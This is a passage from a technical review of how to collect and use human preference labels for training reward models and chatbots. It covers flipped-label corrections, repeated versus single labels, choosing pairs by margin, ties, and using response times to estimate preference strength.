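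Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, instead adjust the model's prediction to account for flipped labels. If the model gives A a probability p and the flip rate is f, their loss compares the label with (1 − f)p + f(1 − p). Christiano and colleagues made the same correction in 2017 when they assumed that 10% of answers were random, equivalent to a flip rate of 5%.

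Labels that contradict a confident prediction have little effect under this loss. If the model gives A a 99% chance of being preferred and the label is B, ordinary training pushes the reward difference towards B with a strength of 0.99. With an assumed flip rate of 20%, this loss pushes with a strength of only 0.03. This limits the damage from wrong labels, but it could also make it harder for the model to correct its own mistakes if it becomes confident too early.

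#### Making the flips cancel

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, use losses that don't require a flip rate. A loss is symmetric if the penalties for a label and for its opposite always add up to the same constant, K. With random flips, the average loss is then

(1 − f) × loss + f × (K − loss) = (1 − 2f) × loss + f × K.

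Flips rescale the loss and add a constant, so the best model is the same as with clean labels.

But symmetric losses recover only the order of the answers. For a single pair, a symmetric loss such as the sigmoid keeps falling as the reward difference grows, whether judgements split 51–49 or 99–1, so in either case the pair ends up with the largest difference that training allows. Ordinary training also recovers the order if it has unlimited data and a flexible enough model, so the practical case for symmetric losses depends on how they perform with limited data.

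#### How well the corrections work

Both groups trained Llama models with about 3 billion parameters on preference data, after flipping some of the labels at random. The original labels came from people for the dialogue and summary pairs and from GPT-4 for the mixed prompts. The win rates in the table come from an AI judge. Wang and colleagues compared each trained model with the model it started from, while Nishimori and colleagues compared its answers with reference answers, so the levels of the win rates are not comparable between the two studies.

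| Study and dataset | Loss | No added flips | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, dialogue | DPO | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
| | Corrected for flips | 90.8% | 90.4% | 85.6% |
| Wang and colleagues, summaries | DPO | 72.2% | 64.6% | 56.1% |
| | Corrected for flips | 86.3% | 85.3% | 77.2% |
| Nishimori and colleagues, dialogue | DPO | 84.5% | 81.8% | 79.6% |
| | Symmetric (sigmoid) | 85.8% | 84.4% | 82.1% |
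| Nishimori and colleagues, mixed prompts | DPO | 60.3% | 58.3% | 55.5% |
| | Symmetric (sigmoid) | 63.3% | 63.5% | 60.7% |

The new losses do better in every column, and their results worsen less as flips increase. But much of the advantage is present even without added flips, where it reaches 14 points for summaries. Wang and colleagues attribute this to errors already in the data. The new losses may instead suit these training settings better, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

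The effect of noise also varies greatly between the studies. On dialogue data from the same collection, adding 40% label flips lowered ordinary DPO's score by 16 points in one study and 5 in the other. The starting models, opponents and judges all differed, so neither figure is a general estimate of how much wrong labels reduce performance.

Results for rDPO conflict even more. With 40% added label flips, it beat DPO by almost 15 points on Wang and colleagues' dialogue data. Nishimori and colleagues found no improvement, even though they gave it the exact rate of added flips. *CompassDPO* (2026) reports an intermediate result on safety data, where rDPO slows the decline but still gets noticeably worse.

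A win rate from an AI judge can also be misleading. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, tested Dr. DPO, a method that gives less weight to labels to which the model assigns low probability. With 40% of labels flipped, its accuracy at predicting human preferences fell from 66.2% to 58.8%, while its win rate rose from 56.7% to 61.7%. The wrong labels probably did not improve the model, so differences of a few points in such tests deserve caution.

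#### What no loss can recover

When two options are nearly tied, a label that is flipped with probability f carries only (1 − 2f)² times as much information as a clean one, whatever the training method. A good loss function makes better use of the remaining information but cannot restore what the flips destroyed.

Errors and real disagreement can't be told apart from the labels on a single pair. A recorded split of 70–30 could come from a population that is split 70–30, or from one that is split 83–17 with 20% of its labels flipped. To recover the true reward difference, the learner has to get the flip rate from another source, such as questions with known answers. *CleanRM* (2026) adds a small number of clean labels to a noisy dataset and reports that chatbots trained with the resulting reward models are safer than those trained with other methods of noise correction.

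Wang and colleagues argue that developers can safely set the assumed flip rate too high. Their proof assumes that every comparison has a certain correct answer, so all disagreement is error. If people are in fact split 70–30, assuming 20% flips turns the split into 83–17. Assuming 30% makes the preference look unanimous, and the reward difference then grows without limit. The order of the two answers is still right in both cases, but the reward difference overstates how many people agree.

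### Simulated people and shared errors

Most of these studies simulate the human labeller. Aouad and colleagues took their labels from reward models, as did Gao and colleagues, and the film-review test used a classifier. The dialogue and summary experiments in the last table started from human labels, but they added errors by flipping labels at random and used AI models as judges.

Those human labels already contained an unknown number of errors, but this matters little for the 1/(1 − 2f)² rule because the shrinking factors multiply. If a dataset already has 20% random flips and a researcher adds 40%, gaps shrink to 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 of their true size. The added flips still multiply the number of labels needed by 1/0.2² = 25.

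A larger problem is that human errors depend on the answers being compared. Nishimori and colleagues allow for errors that favour one position on the screen, which cancel out when the positions are shuffled. They also give the example of an annotator who always favours answers from GPT-4. Shuffling can't cancel that bias, because it depends on the answer's source and not its position. Like the preference for longer answers described earlier, it can reverse a gap instead of shrinking it, and then the 1/(1 − 2f)² rule doesn't apply.

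*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) presents a method meant to predict which labels are likely to be wrong from features of the pair, such as length. The method clearly separated flipped from unflipped labels in tests where the researchers had generated the flips themselves. With real annotators, a pattern linked to length could mean either that length misled people or that they wanted a longer answer.

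## Repeating labels, adding pairs and choosing pairs

A team that can afford 12,000 labels could label 12,000 pairs once each or 4,000 pairs three times each. It also has to choose which pairs to label, because a chatbot can produce far more pairs than the team can pay people to judge.

### One label or three

If each label is right 70% of the time (f = 0.3) and errors are independent, n pairs labelled once are worth 0.16n clean labels by the 1/(1 − 2f)² rule.

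If three people label each pair, the majority is right with probability

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4%.

Each majority label is worth (2 × 0.784 − 1)², or 0.32 clean labels. But the budget covers only n/3 pairs, so together the majority labels are worth about 0.11n clean labels. Giving unanimous votes more weight than 2–1 votes raises this total only to 0.12n.

The table repeats the calculation for other accuracies. Its last column shows the cost of a new pair, excluding labelling, at which the two plans are equally good.

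| Accuracy of one label | Worth per label, single labels | Worth per label, majority of three | Break-even cost of a new pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.6 labels |
| 70% | 0.16 | 0.11 | 1.0 label |
| 90% | 0.64 | 0.30 | 4.1 labels |
| 99% | 0.96 | 0.33 | 49 labels |

If new pairs are free, labelling each pair once is better than repeating labels at every level of label accuracy. One label per pair is enough only because a reward model applies what it learns from one answer to similar answers. Sun and colleagues note that scoring N items separately would take at least about N log N comparisons.

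The calculation treats every dissenting label as an error, but if the population really is split 70–30, the split itself is worth learning. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) analyses this case for items that m people each sort into one of two classes. The results also apply to comparisons if an item's features are the differences between two answers' features. The paper compares training on every label separately with training on the majority vote, and works out how fast the variance in the direction of the learned weights falls as m grows.

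They keep the number of items fixed. A fixed budget of B labels covers only B/m items, and the variance then grows with m as follows, leaving out constants.

| | The model's noise assumption is right | The assumption is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Train on every label | 1/B | m/B |
| Train on the majority vote | √m/B | √m/B |

Repetition therefore never helps here, and it is harmless only if the model describes the noise correctly and uses every label. The model can describe the noise incorrectly if, for example, it treats all annotators alike when they differ in reliability. In that case, majority voting loses less than training on every label.

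Majority voting wastes labels because the result is informative only if the vote could have gone either way. With m votes per pair, this is true only of pairs whose reward difference is within about 1/√m of zero. Majority voting also exaggerates reward differences. If 70% of people prefer one answer in a pair, the majority of nine people will favour it 90% of the time, so a model trained on majority votes learns a reward difference of 2.2 instead of 0.85.

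#### Experiments

Cheng and colleagues tested the theory on 108 photographs of two similar species of blue bird, each with 39 labels. Training on every label gave more accurate and better-calibrated predictions than training on majority votes. They found the same on 441 harder images from a larger collection, but little difference on the full collection, where all labellers agreed on more than 80% of images. These experiments kept the number of images fixed, so they show how to use repeated labels but not whether collecting them is better than labelling more images.

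The evidence from chatbot preferences is mixed. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry reward models on either majority labels or every label. On MultiPref, accuracy was 66.3% with majority labels and 64.8% with every label. On HelpSteer2, it was 68.3% and 67.8%. Each test set had 500 pairs, so these gaps could be due to chance, but they fit the prediction that majority voting works better when the model's assumptions about the noise are wrong.

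Another option is to give unreliable annotators less weight. *RE-PO* (2025) did this for MultiPref's 227 annotators, who supplied about 176 labels each. On the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, which uses an AI judge, the length-corrected win rate rose from 36.7% to 41.1% for one model and from 28.8% to 31.8% for another. The method may treat unusual taste as carelessness, as Gupta and Narayanan's can.

The most direct test of repeating labels when their total number is fixed comes from ordinary text classification and question answering. *Clean or Annotate* (Chen, Yu and Bowman, 2021) compared three ways of using 12,000 labels on each of four tasks. One was to label 10,000 examples once and use the remaining 2,000 labels to check 1,000 suspicious ones. The scores are averages over up to three models.

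| Task | 12,000 examples, one label | 4,000 examples, three labels | 10,000 examples, 1,000 of them checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 81.5 | 80.4 | 81.6 |
| Inference between sentences | 58.7 | 56.9 | 59.1 |
| Sentiment | 61.3 | 59.8 | 62.0 |
| Question answering | 28.6 | 26.9 | 29.2 |

Labelling everything three times did worst on every task and with every model. Checking did better than single labels by a smaller margin, which on each task was within the usual variation between training runs.

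### When repetition is worth the money

Repeating labels makes sense when pairs are scarce or expensive. If experts have to write both answers, a new pair may cost as much as dozens of labels. In that case, repetition is the better choice at most accuracies, as the last column of the first table shows.

Errors can also fail to average out when a large network trains on a small dataset for many passes, because it can memorise each wrong label. Chen, Yu and Bowman cite a 2016 result by Ashish Khetan and Sewoong Oh in which single labels outperform repeated ones once annotators are accurate enough. Below that level of accuracy, repeating labels may be safer.

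A system that has to identify contested pairs needs several labels for each pair, since one label can't show a split. Four are often too few, because about a quarter of pairs on which people split 70–30 will get four identical labels. With ten labels, this falls to 3%.

#### Evaluation sets

For evaluation, the best number of labels depends on the score. If the score is a simple average over pairs, such as one chatbot's win rate over another, its variance is

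(m × variance between pairs + average variance within a pair) ÷ B,

which is lowest when m is 1.

Other scores compare a model's prediction with how people split on each pair. Suppose every pair splits 70–30, and the score is the average distance between the predicted and observed shares. With one label per pair, the observed share is always 0 or 1. A model that correctly predicts 70% is off by 0.42 on average, while an overconfident model that always predicts 100% scores better because it is off by only 0.30. With 100 labels per pair, the correct model's error falls to about 0.04 and the overconfident model's stays at 0.30.

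This helps explain some very high recommendations. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) simulated comparisons between two AI models and found that, for a fixed budget, as many as 100 responses per item can make the result more reproducible than fewer responses on more items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounts for the effect of one person's habits on the many items they rate. For one error measure, this raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 on a set of chatbot safety ratings, and from 9 to 20 on toxicity data.

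By contrast, *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) found that one or two raters per input were best at most budgets. The study used crowd workers to evaluate explanations of what individual neurons in a network respond to. Each explanation's score combined ratings of many inputs, so adding inputs helped more than adding raters.

### Checking only the suspicious labels

Repeating only the labels that look wrong takes fewer judgements than repeating them all. Chen, Yu and Bowman trained a model on the 10,000 single labels and stopped before it could memorise the errors. They then collected two more labels for each of the 1,000 examples where the model's prediction most strongly contradicted the label. On the sentiment task, 57% of the flagged labels were wrong.

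The selection is essential. When they chose the 1,000 examples at random, a mid-sized model scored lower on all four tasks than with 12,000 single labels. The best split they tried, tested on sentiment only, used two thirds of the same budget for 8,000 single labels and the remaining third to check 2,000 examples.

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to chatbot preferences. An AI model first labels every pair, and a reward model learns from those labels. A label is probably right if the reward model scores the chosen answer much higher than the rejected one. If the rejected answer scores much higher, the method reverses the label without human review. People judge the pairs that fall just short of the threshold for reversal, then the reward model trains again and the cycle repeats. On two datasets, this matched the accuracy of full human labelling with 6% to 7%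 of the human labels.

That saving depends on most of the initial AI labels being right. The method also treats the human label as correct, so it can't distinguish an AI mistake from a pair on which people disagree.

### When more pairs add nothing

The case for adding pairs assumes that errors are independent. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, collected preference data from more than 40 public sources. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve a reward model trained on a cleaned version of an existing set of 80,000 pairs.

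Random flips are an unlikely explanation. Even with 40% of labels flipped, 12 million pairs would be worth 480,000 clean ones, several times the starting set. Probably either the errors were systematic, for example because labellers shared a preference for a certain style, or the sources followed conflicting standards.

Adding more curated pairs kept improving the model. Training on 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs, was enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion.

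The curation had two stages.

1. Over eight rounds, people checked a small set of labels and a reward model trained on labels from AI judges. The researchers looked for checked pairs that the reward model got wrong, and retrieved up to eight similar pairs for each. AI judges then labelled these, with examples of human judgements to guide them. This stage covered about a million pairs.
2. The best reward model from the first stage went through the remaining tens of millions of pairs. If it agreed with the existing label, the pair could stay. Otherwise AI judges decided. A second reward model, trained only on labels that people had checked, provided another filter.

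Liu, Zeng and colleagues also tried adding discarded pairs with their labels reversed, and the final model's average over seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6. Reversing labels can only help if most of them were wrong, so the discarded pairs contained information that was useful once the labels were reversed.

In tests on the first round, selection by AI judges alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points and human checking raised it by 2.3, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from human checking. A separate test started from a reward model that scored 71.0 and varied the resources available to the annotators.

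| What annotators had | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and both answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and of what a good answer needs | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and a detailed protocol | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Each row used a different subset of the data, which alone could account for differences of up to 0.6 points, but the last gain is much larger. When annotators can't tell whether code works, a label from one who runs it is probably more useful than guesses from three.

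### Three meanings of "margin"

Once the labels are reliable, a team can choose the pairs a model will learn most from. Most methods choose pairs by margin, the difference in score between two answers, but researchers use "margin" for three different quantities.

- The true reward difference describes what people prefer, but nobody observes it directly.
- The estimated margin is the difference between the scores that a reward model or an AI rater gives the two answers. It can be large when people are evenly split, or small because the reward model missed an important error.
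- The implicit margin describes the chatbot being trained. In DPO, an answer's implicit reward is a constant times the logarithm of how much training has changed that answer's probability. If training has tripled the probability of A and halved that of B, and the constant is 0.1, the implicit margin is 0.1 × log 6, or 0.18.

Before DPO starts, the chatbot is identical to its reference model, so every implicit margin is zero, even for a good answer paired with a useless one. A small implicit margin may therefore mean only that the chatbot hasn't learned about the pair yet.

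### The case for small margins

The case for small margins follows from Fisher information: a label teaches a model most when its prediction is close to even.

Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, tested whether choosing pairs by their implicit margin could save annotation costs. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on 10,000 pairs, then had it write eight answers to each of 20,000 instructions. For each instruction, they chose one of the 28 possible pairs to label. Pairs with the smallest implicit margin gave the best model, followed by random pairs and then pairs with the largest margin.

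They also selected pairs from the whole dataset, by drawing random pairs of answers and ranking them by margin. After training on the 15,000 pairs with the smallest margins, adding the 5,000 with the largest made the model worse. Over several rounds of training, choosing pairs with small margins kept improving the model, while choosing at random helped little or not at all. Using more of the labels in early rounds than in late ones also worked better.

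The model's implicit ranking matched the label on 54% to 55% of small-margin pairs and 61% to 63% of large-margin pairs. It was therefore close to guessing on the small-margin pairs, which it learned most from. It also disagreed with the label on more than a third of the large-margin pairs, where it seemed most sure, so a large implicit margin is poor evidence of a clear preference.

A reward model supplied the labels in place of human experts. It labels a near tie the same way every time, whereas people would disagree. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of asking about uncertain pairs without the noise of human answers.

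### The case for large margins

A label is more likely to be right when the estimated margin between the two answers is large. Suppose an AI rater scores each answer with a typical error of half a point, and all true differences are equally likely beforehand. The higher-scored answer is then the worse one 36% of the time when the recorded gap is 0.25 points, but only 0.2% of the time when the gap is 2 points.

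Many datasets contain a lot of pairs whose two answers have similar ratings. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* that the ratings differ by less than one point in about half of the 61,000 AI-rated pairs in UltraFeedback. They divided the dataset into three levels of difficulty by rating gap and trained a model with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. Performance on AlpacaEval 2 fell steadily as the gaps shrank. Training on small-gap pairs was also slower, and the model separated the chosen answers from the rejected ones less well.

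Wrong labels may not be the only reason. DPO trains a model to widen the difference between two answers, and it can do so while making both less likely. This is more of a problem when the answers are similar. In pairs with a large rating gap, the preferred answer may also be better, since a high rating for one answer makes a large gap more likely. The experiment doesn't separate these effects.

Pang and colleagues then applied DPO to the pairs with larger gaps, and afterwards trained the model to imitate the chosen answer in the 7,387 difficult pairs, whose gaps were below 0.5. This worked better than applying DPO to all the pairs. When two answers are about equally good, imitating the worse one does little harm, so a small-gap pair can be useful even if its label is random.

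*HPS* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) also uses close answers, giving more weight to rejected answers that score nearly as high as the preferred one. This method raised the average margin between the preferred answer and its closest rival by 89% over other methods, but the trained model's average reward stayed about the same. The larger margin is useful for avoiding harmful answers that resemble good ones, but the unchanged reward makes the result weaker evidence that close pairs improve quality in general.

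### How far the two cases conflict

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, combine the two kinds of margin. With the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model, ideal training makes the implicit margin equal to the true reward difference. They use a reward model's estimate in its place and score each pair by what remains to be learned:

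size of the estimated margin − size of the implicit margin.

A pair scores high when the reward model clearly distinguishes its two responses but the chatbot doesn't yet. When two chatbots were trained on the top 40% of a dataset, as ranked by each of several selection rules, this rule gave the best results for both.

The formula explains much of the apparent conflict because it predicts what each experiment found. Pang and colleagues started DPO from a fresh model, whose implicit margins were all zero, so the formula favours pairs with the largest estimated margins. Yang and colleagues had no estimated margins and started from a model that had already learned from 10,000 pairs, so the formula favours pairs with the smallest implicit margins.

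| Study | Margin used for choosing | Source of the labels | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Implicit | Reward model | Smallest |
| Pang and colleagues | Estimated, from AI ratings | AI ratings | Largest, with DPO |
| Huang and colleagues | Estimated minus implicit | Reward model | Highest |

The formula ignores the direction of both margins, and Huang and colleagues give an example that shows why. A reward model preferred a wrong answer by 6.2, while the chatbot preferred the right one by 5.5. Training on this pair would teach the chatbot the error, yet if direction counted, the chatbot would seem to have 11.7 left to learn from it, almost seven times the dataset's average. Ignoring direction gives 0.7, below the average of about 1.3 for that measure.

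But the same rule would reject a pair where the chatbot is confidently wrong and the reward model is right, although the chatbot would learn the most from such a pair. A human label is probably worth buying when the two models disagree this strongly. The rule also needs both margins to be on the same scale. The constant in the implicit reward sets that scale, and changing it can turn the rule into either of the simpler ones.

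All of these experiments used labels from other models rather than humans, so they don't fully resolve the conflict. They can't show how much human noise on near ties would reduce the benefit of small implicit margins.

The best pairs to compare may be answers to different prompts. A chatbot's answers to the same prompt are often close in quality. Sun and colleagues find no inherent advantage in comparing only answers to the same prompt, and their analysis favours comparisons across prompts. But people may find these comparisons hard to make, such as deciding whether a good recipe is better than a mediocre proof.

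### True ties

A prediction near 50–50 can mean that the model lacks data or that people are split. If the model lacks data and the true preference is 90–10, a few more labels reveal it and can also improve predictions for similar pairs. If people are split, more labels only confirm the tie.

Five labels on a pair give a rough indication of whether it is a tie. At least four of them agree 92% of the time when people split 90–10 on the pair, and 38% of the time when it is an exact tie. Training several reward models on different parts of the data is a cheaper way to get a hint. If their predictions for a pair differ, more data could settle it. If they all predict an even split, the pair is more likely to be a tie.

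Ties can use up a large part of the budget. MultiPref annotators could call a tie, and did so in 26% of the judgements that *ResponseRank* (2025) used. *ResponseRank* ignored those judgements in training. At the same rate, buying 10,000 labels would leave about 7,400 to train on.

An AI judge is poor at detecting contested pairs. Zhang and colleagues had one compare answers from MultiPref. It picked a winner in 74% of contested pairs, about as often as in pairs where people agreed which answer was better (73%). In pairs that people agreed were ties, it picked a winner 43% of the time.

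Reward models that predict a spread of opinion do better, but they have to be trained on pairs with several labels. Buying repeated labels for part of a dataset is therefore worthwhile, since a model trained on them can be used to look for contested pairs in the rest. Zhang and colleagues applied their model to a public benchmark that had no human labels for disagreement, and read the 50 prompts it rated most divisive. For 21 of these prompts, some answers complied and others refused. Another 8 prompts were ambiguous.

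### A decision procedure

The following order suits a team buying human labels to train a chatbot or reward model. The exact proportions are rules of thumb.

1. Start with the pilot described earlier, with at least four labels per pair. If people often disagree because they lack information, improve the instructions and tools before buying more labels.
2. Compare the cost of a new pair with the cost of a label. If the pair is cheaper, plan on one label per pair. If it costs several times as much, repeat labels, and train on every label or weight the votes by how clear they were.
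3. Set aside a random evaluation set that no selection rule touches. Give each pair one label if the score is an average win rate, and many if it depends on how people split.
4. Spend about two thirds of the training budget on single labels for new pairs. At the start, prefer pairs with a clear estimated margin. Once the chatbot has learned from them, move to pairs with small implicit margins or where the chatbot and the reward model contradict each other. Keep some random pairs in every batch, in case both models are wrong in the same way.
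5. Spend the rest on second and third opinions where a trained model contradicts the label.
6. If a pair is still split after about five labels, stop. Record the split and keep it in the data, or use the pair only for imitation if both answers are good.
7. After each batch, check the score on the evaluation set. If a large batch adds nothing, have people examine a random sample of its labels before buying more from the same source.

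## Asking for more than a binary answer

Another way to reduce the number of judgements needed is to learn more from each one. Binary answers can give little information about the strength of a preference, for example when nearly everyone chooses the same option. In such cases, some of the missing information can come from the time a person takes to decide, a grade such as "slightly better", or the option to call a tie.

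### Response time and the diffusion model

People tend to decide faster when they strongly prefer one option. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* describes this with a diffusion model from psychology, which resembles Wald's test running inside one person's head. Evidence for one option over the other builds up over time, with random fluctuations. The person picks the first option if the evidence reaches an upper barrier, and the second if it reaches a lower barrier at the same distance. The average speed at which the evidence builds up is the drift, which represents how much better the first option is. The model gives

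p = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−2 × barrier × drift)),

mean decision time = barrier × (2p − 1) ÷ drift.

The formula for p is the Bradley–Terry model with a reward difference of 2 × barrier × drift. The formula for time is distance divided by speed, as in Wald's test. When the drift is zero, the mean time is the barrier squared. A cautious person has a higher barrier, so they decide more slowly but more consistently.

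If a choice scores 1 for the first option and −1 for the second, the mean choice is 2p − 1. Rearranging the formula for time then gives a simple estimator:

drift ÷ barrier = mean choice ÷ mean decision time.

Suppose a person picks the first option every time on two pairs, taking an average of 0.4 seconds on one pair and 0.8 seconds on the other. The choices are identical, but the estimated preference strengths are 2.5 and 1.25, so the preference on the faster pair looks twice as strong.

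With a barrier of 1, the choice alone gives information about the drift equal to four times the variance of the choice. The choice and its decision time together give information equal to the mean decision time, because each moment of the process adds the same amount. The table shows how many judgements are needed in each case to measure a reward difference with a standard error of 0.5.

| Drift | p | Information, choice only | Information, choice and time | Judgements, choice only | Judgements, choice and time |
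|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| 0.42 | 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 19 | 17 |
| 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.73 | 44 | 22 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 226 | 33 |
| 2.3 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 404 | 38 |

Recording decision times doesn't reduce the number of judgements needed when people are evenly split between two options, but it cuts the number almost sevenfold at a drift of 2. For a reward difference of 10, the number falls from about 88,000 to 80, because it grows only in proportion to the difference when times are recorded. These figures assume that the barrier is known and that people decide exactly as the model describes.

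The paper's guarantee is weaker when a dataset contains many different pairs. It weights every pair equally, by the smallest mean decision time of any pair in the data. Adding one pair with a drift of 10 lowers that weight to 0.1, even for near ties. The guarantee is only an upper bound on the error, though, and in simulations the estimator did no worse on weak preferences than one that used choices alone.

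#### Simulations from three datasets

The paper tested the estimator on finding one person's favourite option within a fixed amount of that person's time. The algorithm splits the time into phases and drops the options with the lowest estimated quality after each phase.

| Dataset | Participants | Options per participant |
|---|---|---|
| Choices between gambles, each offering one of two foods | 42 | 31 to 95 |
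| Yes-or-no choices between a snack and a fixed reference snack | 31 | 17 |
| Choices between two snacks | 39 | 21 |

The researchers fitted the diffusion model to each participant's real choices and decision times, then used it to simulate 300 runs of each method. On all three datasets, adding decision times reduced how often the algorithm recommended the wrong option.

Another method used only choices and concentrated on pairs it expected to be close, but it did worse than choosing pairs without regard to closeness. The paper gives two reasons: people take longer to answer close pairs, and the algorithm doesn't know in advance which pairs are close. The second reason is probably more important, because with a barrier of 1, a choice on a near tie takes only about twice as long as one at a drift of 2 but gives 14 times as much information.

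The fitted models generated every simulated answer, so these results show how useful response times are if the diffusion model is right, but they don't test that assumption.

### When each pair has only one answer

The estimator needs several judgements on each pair to calculate the two means, but preference datasets for chatbots often have only one. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) solves this by training in stages.

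1. Train an ordinary reward model on the choices, to get a rough reward difference for each pair.
2. Predict the mean decision time for each pair, from the diffusion formula or with a second model.
3. Train the final reward model so that its reward difference multiplied by the predicted time matches the choice. Before this comparison, correct the choice by subtracting the rough reward difference times the amount by which the actual time exceeded the prediction.

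The correction in the last step makes the method tolerant of poor early estimates. Small errors in the rough rewards and predicted times largely cancel, and only their squares and products affect the final model. Sawarni and his co-authors also prove a tighter guarantee, which averages over pairs instead of weighting every pair as if it were the fastest.

In simulations with 5 and 10 features, the error of ordinary training grew rapidly as the true rewards became larger, and the new method had the lowest error throughout. A larger test used Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 AI-generated images. An existing reward model supplied the true rewards, and the diffusion model generated the choices and response times. The new method again had lower error and regret than training on choices alone. The test contains no human response times, so it has the same limitation as the snack simulations.

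### Raters who differ in speed or taste

A slow rater may simply be cautious. On an evenly matched pair, a person with twice the barrier of another takes four times as long on average. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* avoids this problem by fitting each person separately, which requires many judgements per person. Sawarni and colleagues instead assume that everyone has the same barrier and reward function.

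*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) keeps the common barrier but lets tastes differ. Suppose 70% of people mildly prefer A, with a drift of 0.5 towards it, and 30% strongly prefer B, with a drift of 2 towards it. With a barrier of 1, A wins about 52% of judgements, although the average drift favours B by 0.25. No number of binary answers can reveal that the average favours B, but the fastest answers mostly favour B.

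The method converts each response time into an estimate of preference strength, gives it the sign of the choice, and averages these estimates across raters. It estimates the barrier from how rare very fast answers are. Raters can be anonymous, and each needs to answer only once.

A test of the method on real response times used 13,793 choices that 98 people made between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. The goal was to estimate the average weights that people gave to money and delay. With 5,000 judgements, the direction of the method's estimate was about 4 degrees from the target, compared with about 6.5 degrees for an estimate from choices alone. The choice-only error had stopped falling by then, as the theory predicts, but it was already small.

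#### Ranking times within each rater

*ResponseRank* makes a weaker assumption, which is that a rater's faster answers tend to reflect stronger preferences than the same rater's slower ones.

1. Group the comparisons by rater, and by text length if that affects the times.
2. Within each group, rank the comparisons from fastest to slowest.
3. Add an imaginary comparison with a reward difference of zero at the bottom.
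4. Train the reward model so that its reward differences, measured in favour of the chosen answers, reproduce these rankings.

The imaginary comparison pushes the reward of each chosen answer above that of the rejected one. In a group with only one comparison, the method is the same as ordinary Bradley–Terry training. Differences in speed between raters have no effect, because the method never ranks times from different raters together.

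On three kinds of simulated data, in which speed varied between groups, the method matched Bradley–Terry using 61% to 83% as many comparisons. Another method, which converted times into reward differences with a formula but didn't adjust for speed, did worse than ignoring times.

The version that used real response times performed poorly on the chatbot answers in MultiPref, even though it grouped comparisons by rater and length. This may be because annotators also had to grade and justify their choices, so the recorded times covered much more than the decision.

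Ranking pairs by how many of their four annotators agreed worked much better. It raised the RewardBench 2 benchmark score by 3.0 percentage points and matched Bradley–Terry with about 30% fewer pairs. But measuring agreement required four labels per pair, so a team that would otherwise label each pair once would not cut its judgements by 30%.

### When response times mislead

The diffusion model describes the time people spend weighing two options. A recorded response time also includes reading, which can take far longer than deciding when the options are chatbot answers. If someone reads for 60 seconds and decides in 3, making the answers 10% longer adds 6 seconds of reading, twice the decision time.

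In the food and snack data, people took 0.4 to 0.7 seconds on average to take in the options, and leaving this time in the response times made almost no difference. But the simulations treated it as constant for each person, which may be reasonable for pictures of snacks but not for texts of different lengths.

Distraction is a particular problem for methods that use mean times. If a rater answers 19 questions in 5 seconds each and takes a ten-minute break during the twentieth, the mean rises to about 35 seconds and the estimated preference strength falls to a seventh of its value. *ResponseRank* uses only the order of the times, so the break would only move one comparison to the bottom of its ranking.

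Difficulty can also affect response time independently of strength of preference. Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024), in *Time is Knowledge*, discuss a well-known example in which people choose between a trip to Paris and the same trip plus one dollar. They answer quickly because the choice is simple, not because they care much about the dollar. Choosing between Paris and Rome takes longer, even for someone with a much stronger preference. People may also answer some questions by instinct and others by deliberation. Benkert and colleagues suggest dividing each person's response times by their time on a baseline question, which corrects for general speed but not for confusion about a particular question.

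#### A check on the winner

Wrong assumptions about noise can lead a system to infer the wrong preference even when it doesn't use response times. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) shows that an option can win most judgements and still have the lower average quality, if the preferences against it are fewer but much stronger. The usual models rule this out by assuming symmetric noise, an assumption that can't be tested from choices alone.

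They prove that response times can make the assumption unnecessary. For example, A might beat B in 60 of 100 judgements. If B is never ahead when the votes are counted from fastest to slowest, A's average quality is at least as high as B's, whatever the shape of the noise. But if 15 of the 20 fastest answers favour B, the 60–40 result doesn't establish which is better on average. The theorem concerns the true probabilities, so small leads early in the count could be due to chance. It also requires that stronger preferences lead to faster answers, so differences in reading time or difficulty could make its conclusion wrong.

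Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also show that mean and median response times are the wrong basis for comparing preference strength across pairs. If the noise is symmetric and the winner receives a share p of the votes, the right measure is the response time within which a fraction (1 − p)/p of the winner's votes were cast. That fraction is 11% for a 90–10 pair and 67% for a 60–40 pair.

### Graded answers

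A more direct way to learn how strongly people prefer an answer is to ask them. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a model in which a person perceives the reward difference with some noise and reports the grade that the perceived difference falls into. The model learns the thresholds between grades from the data together with the rewards.

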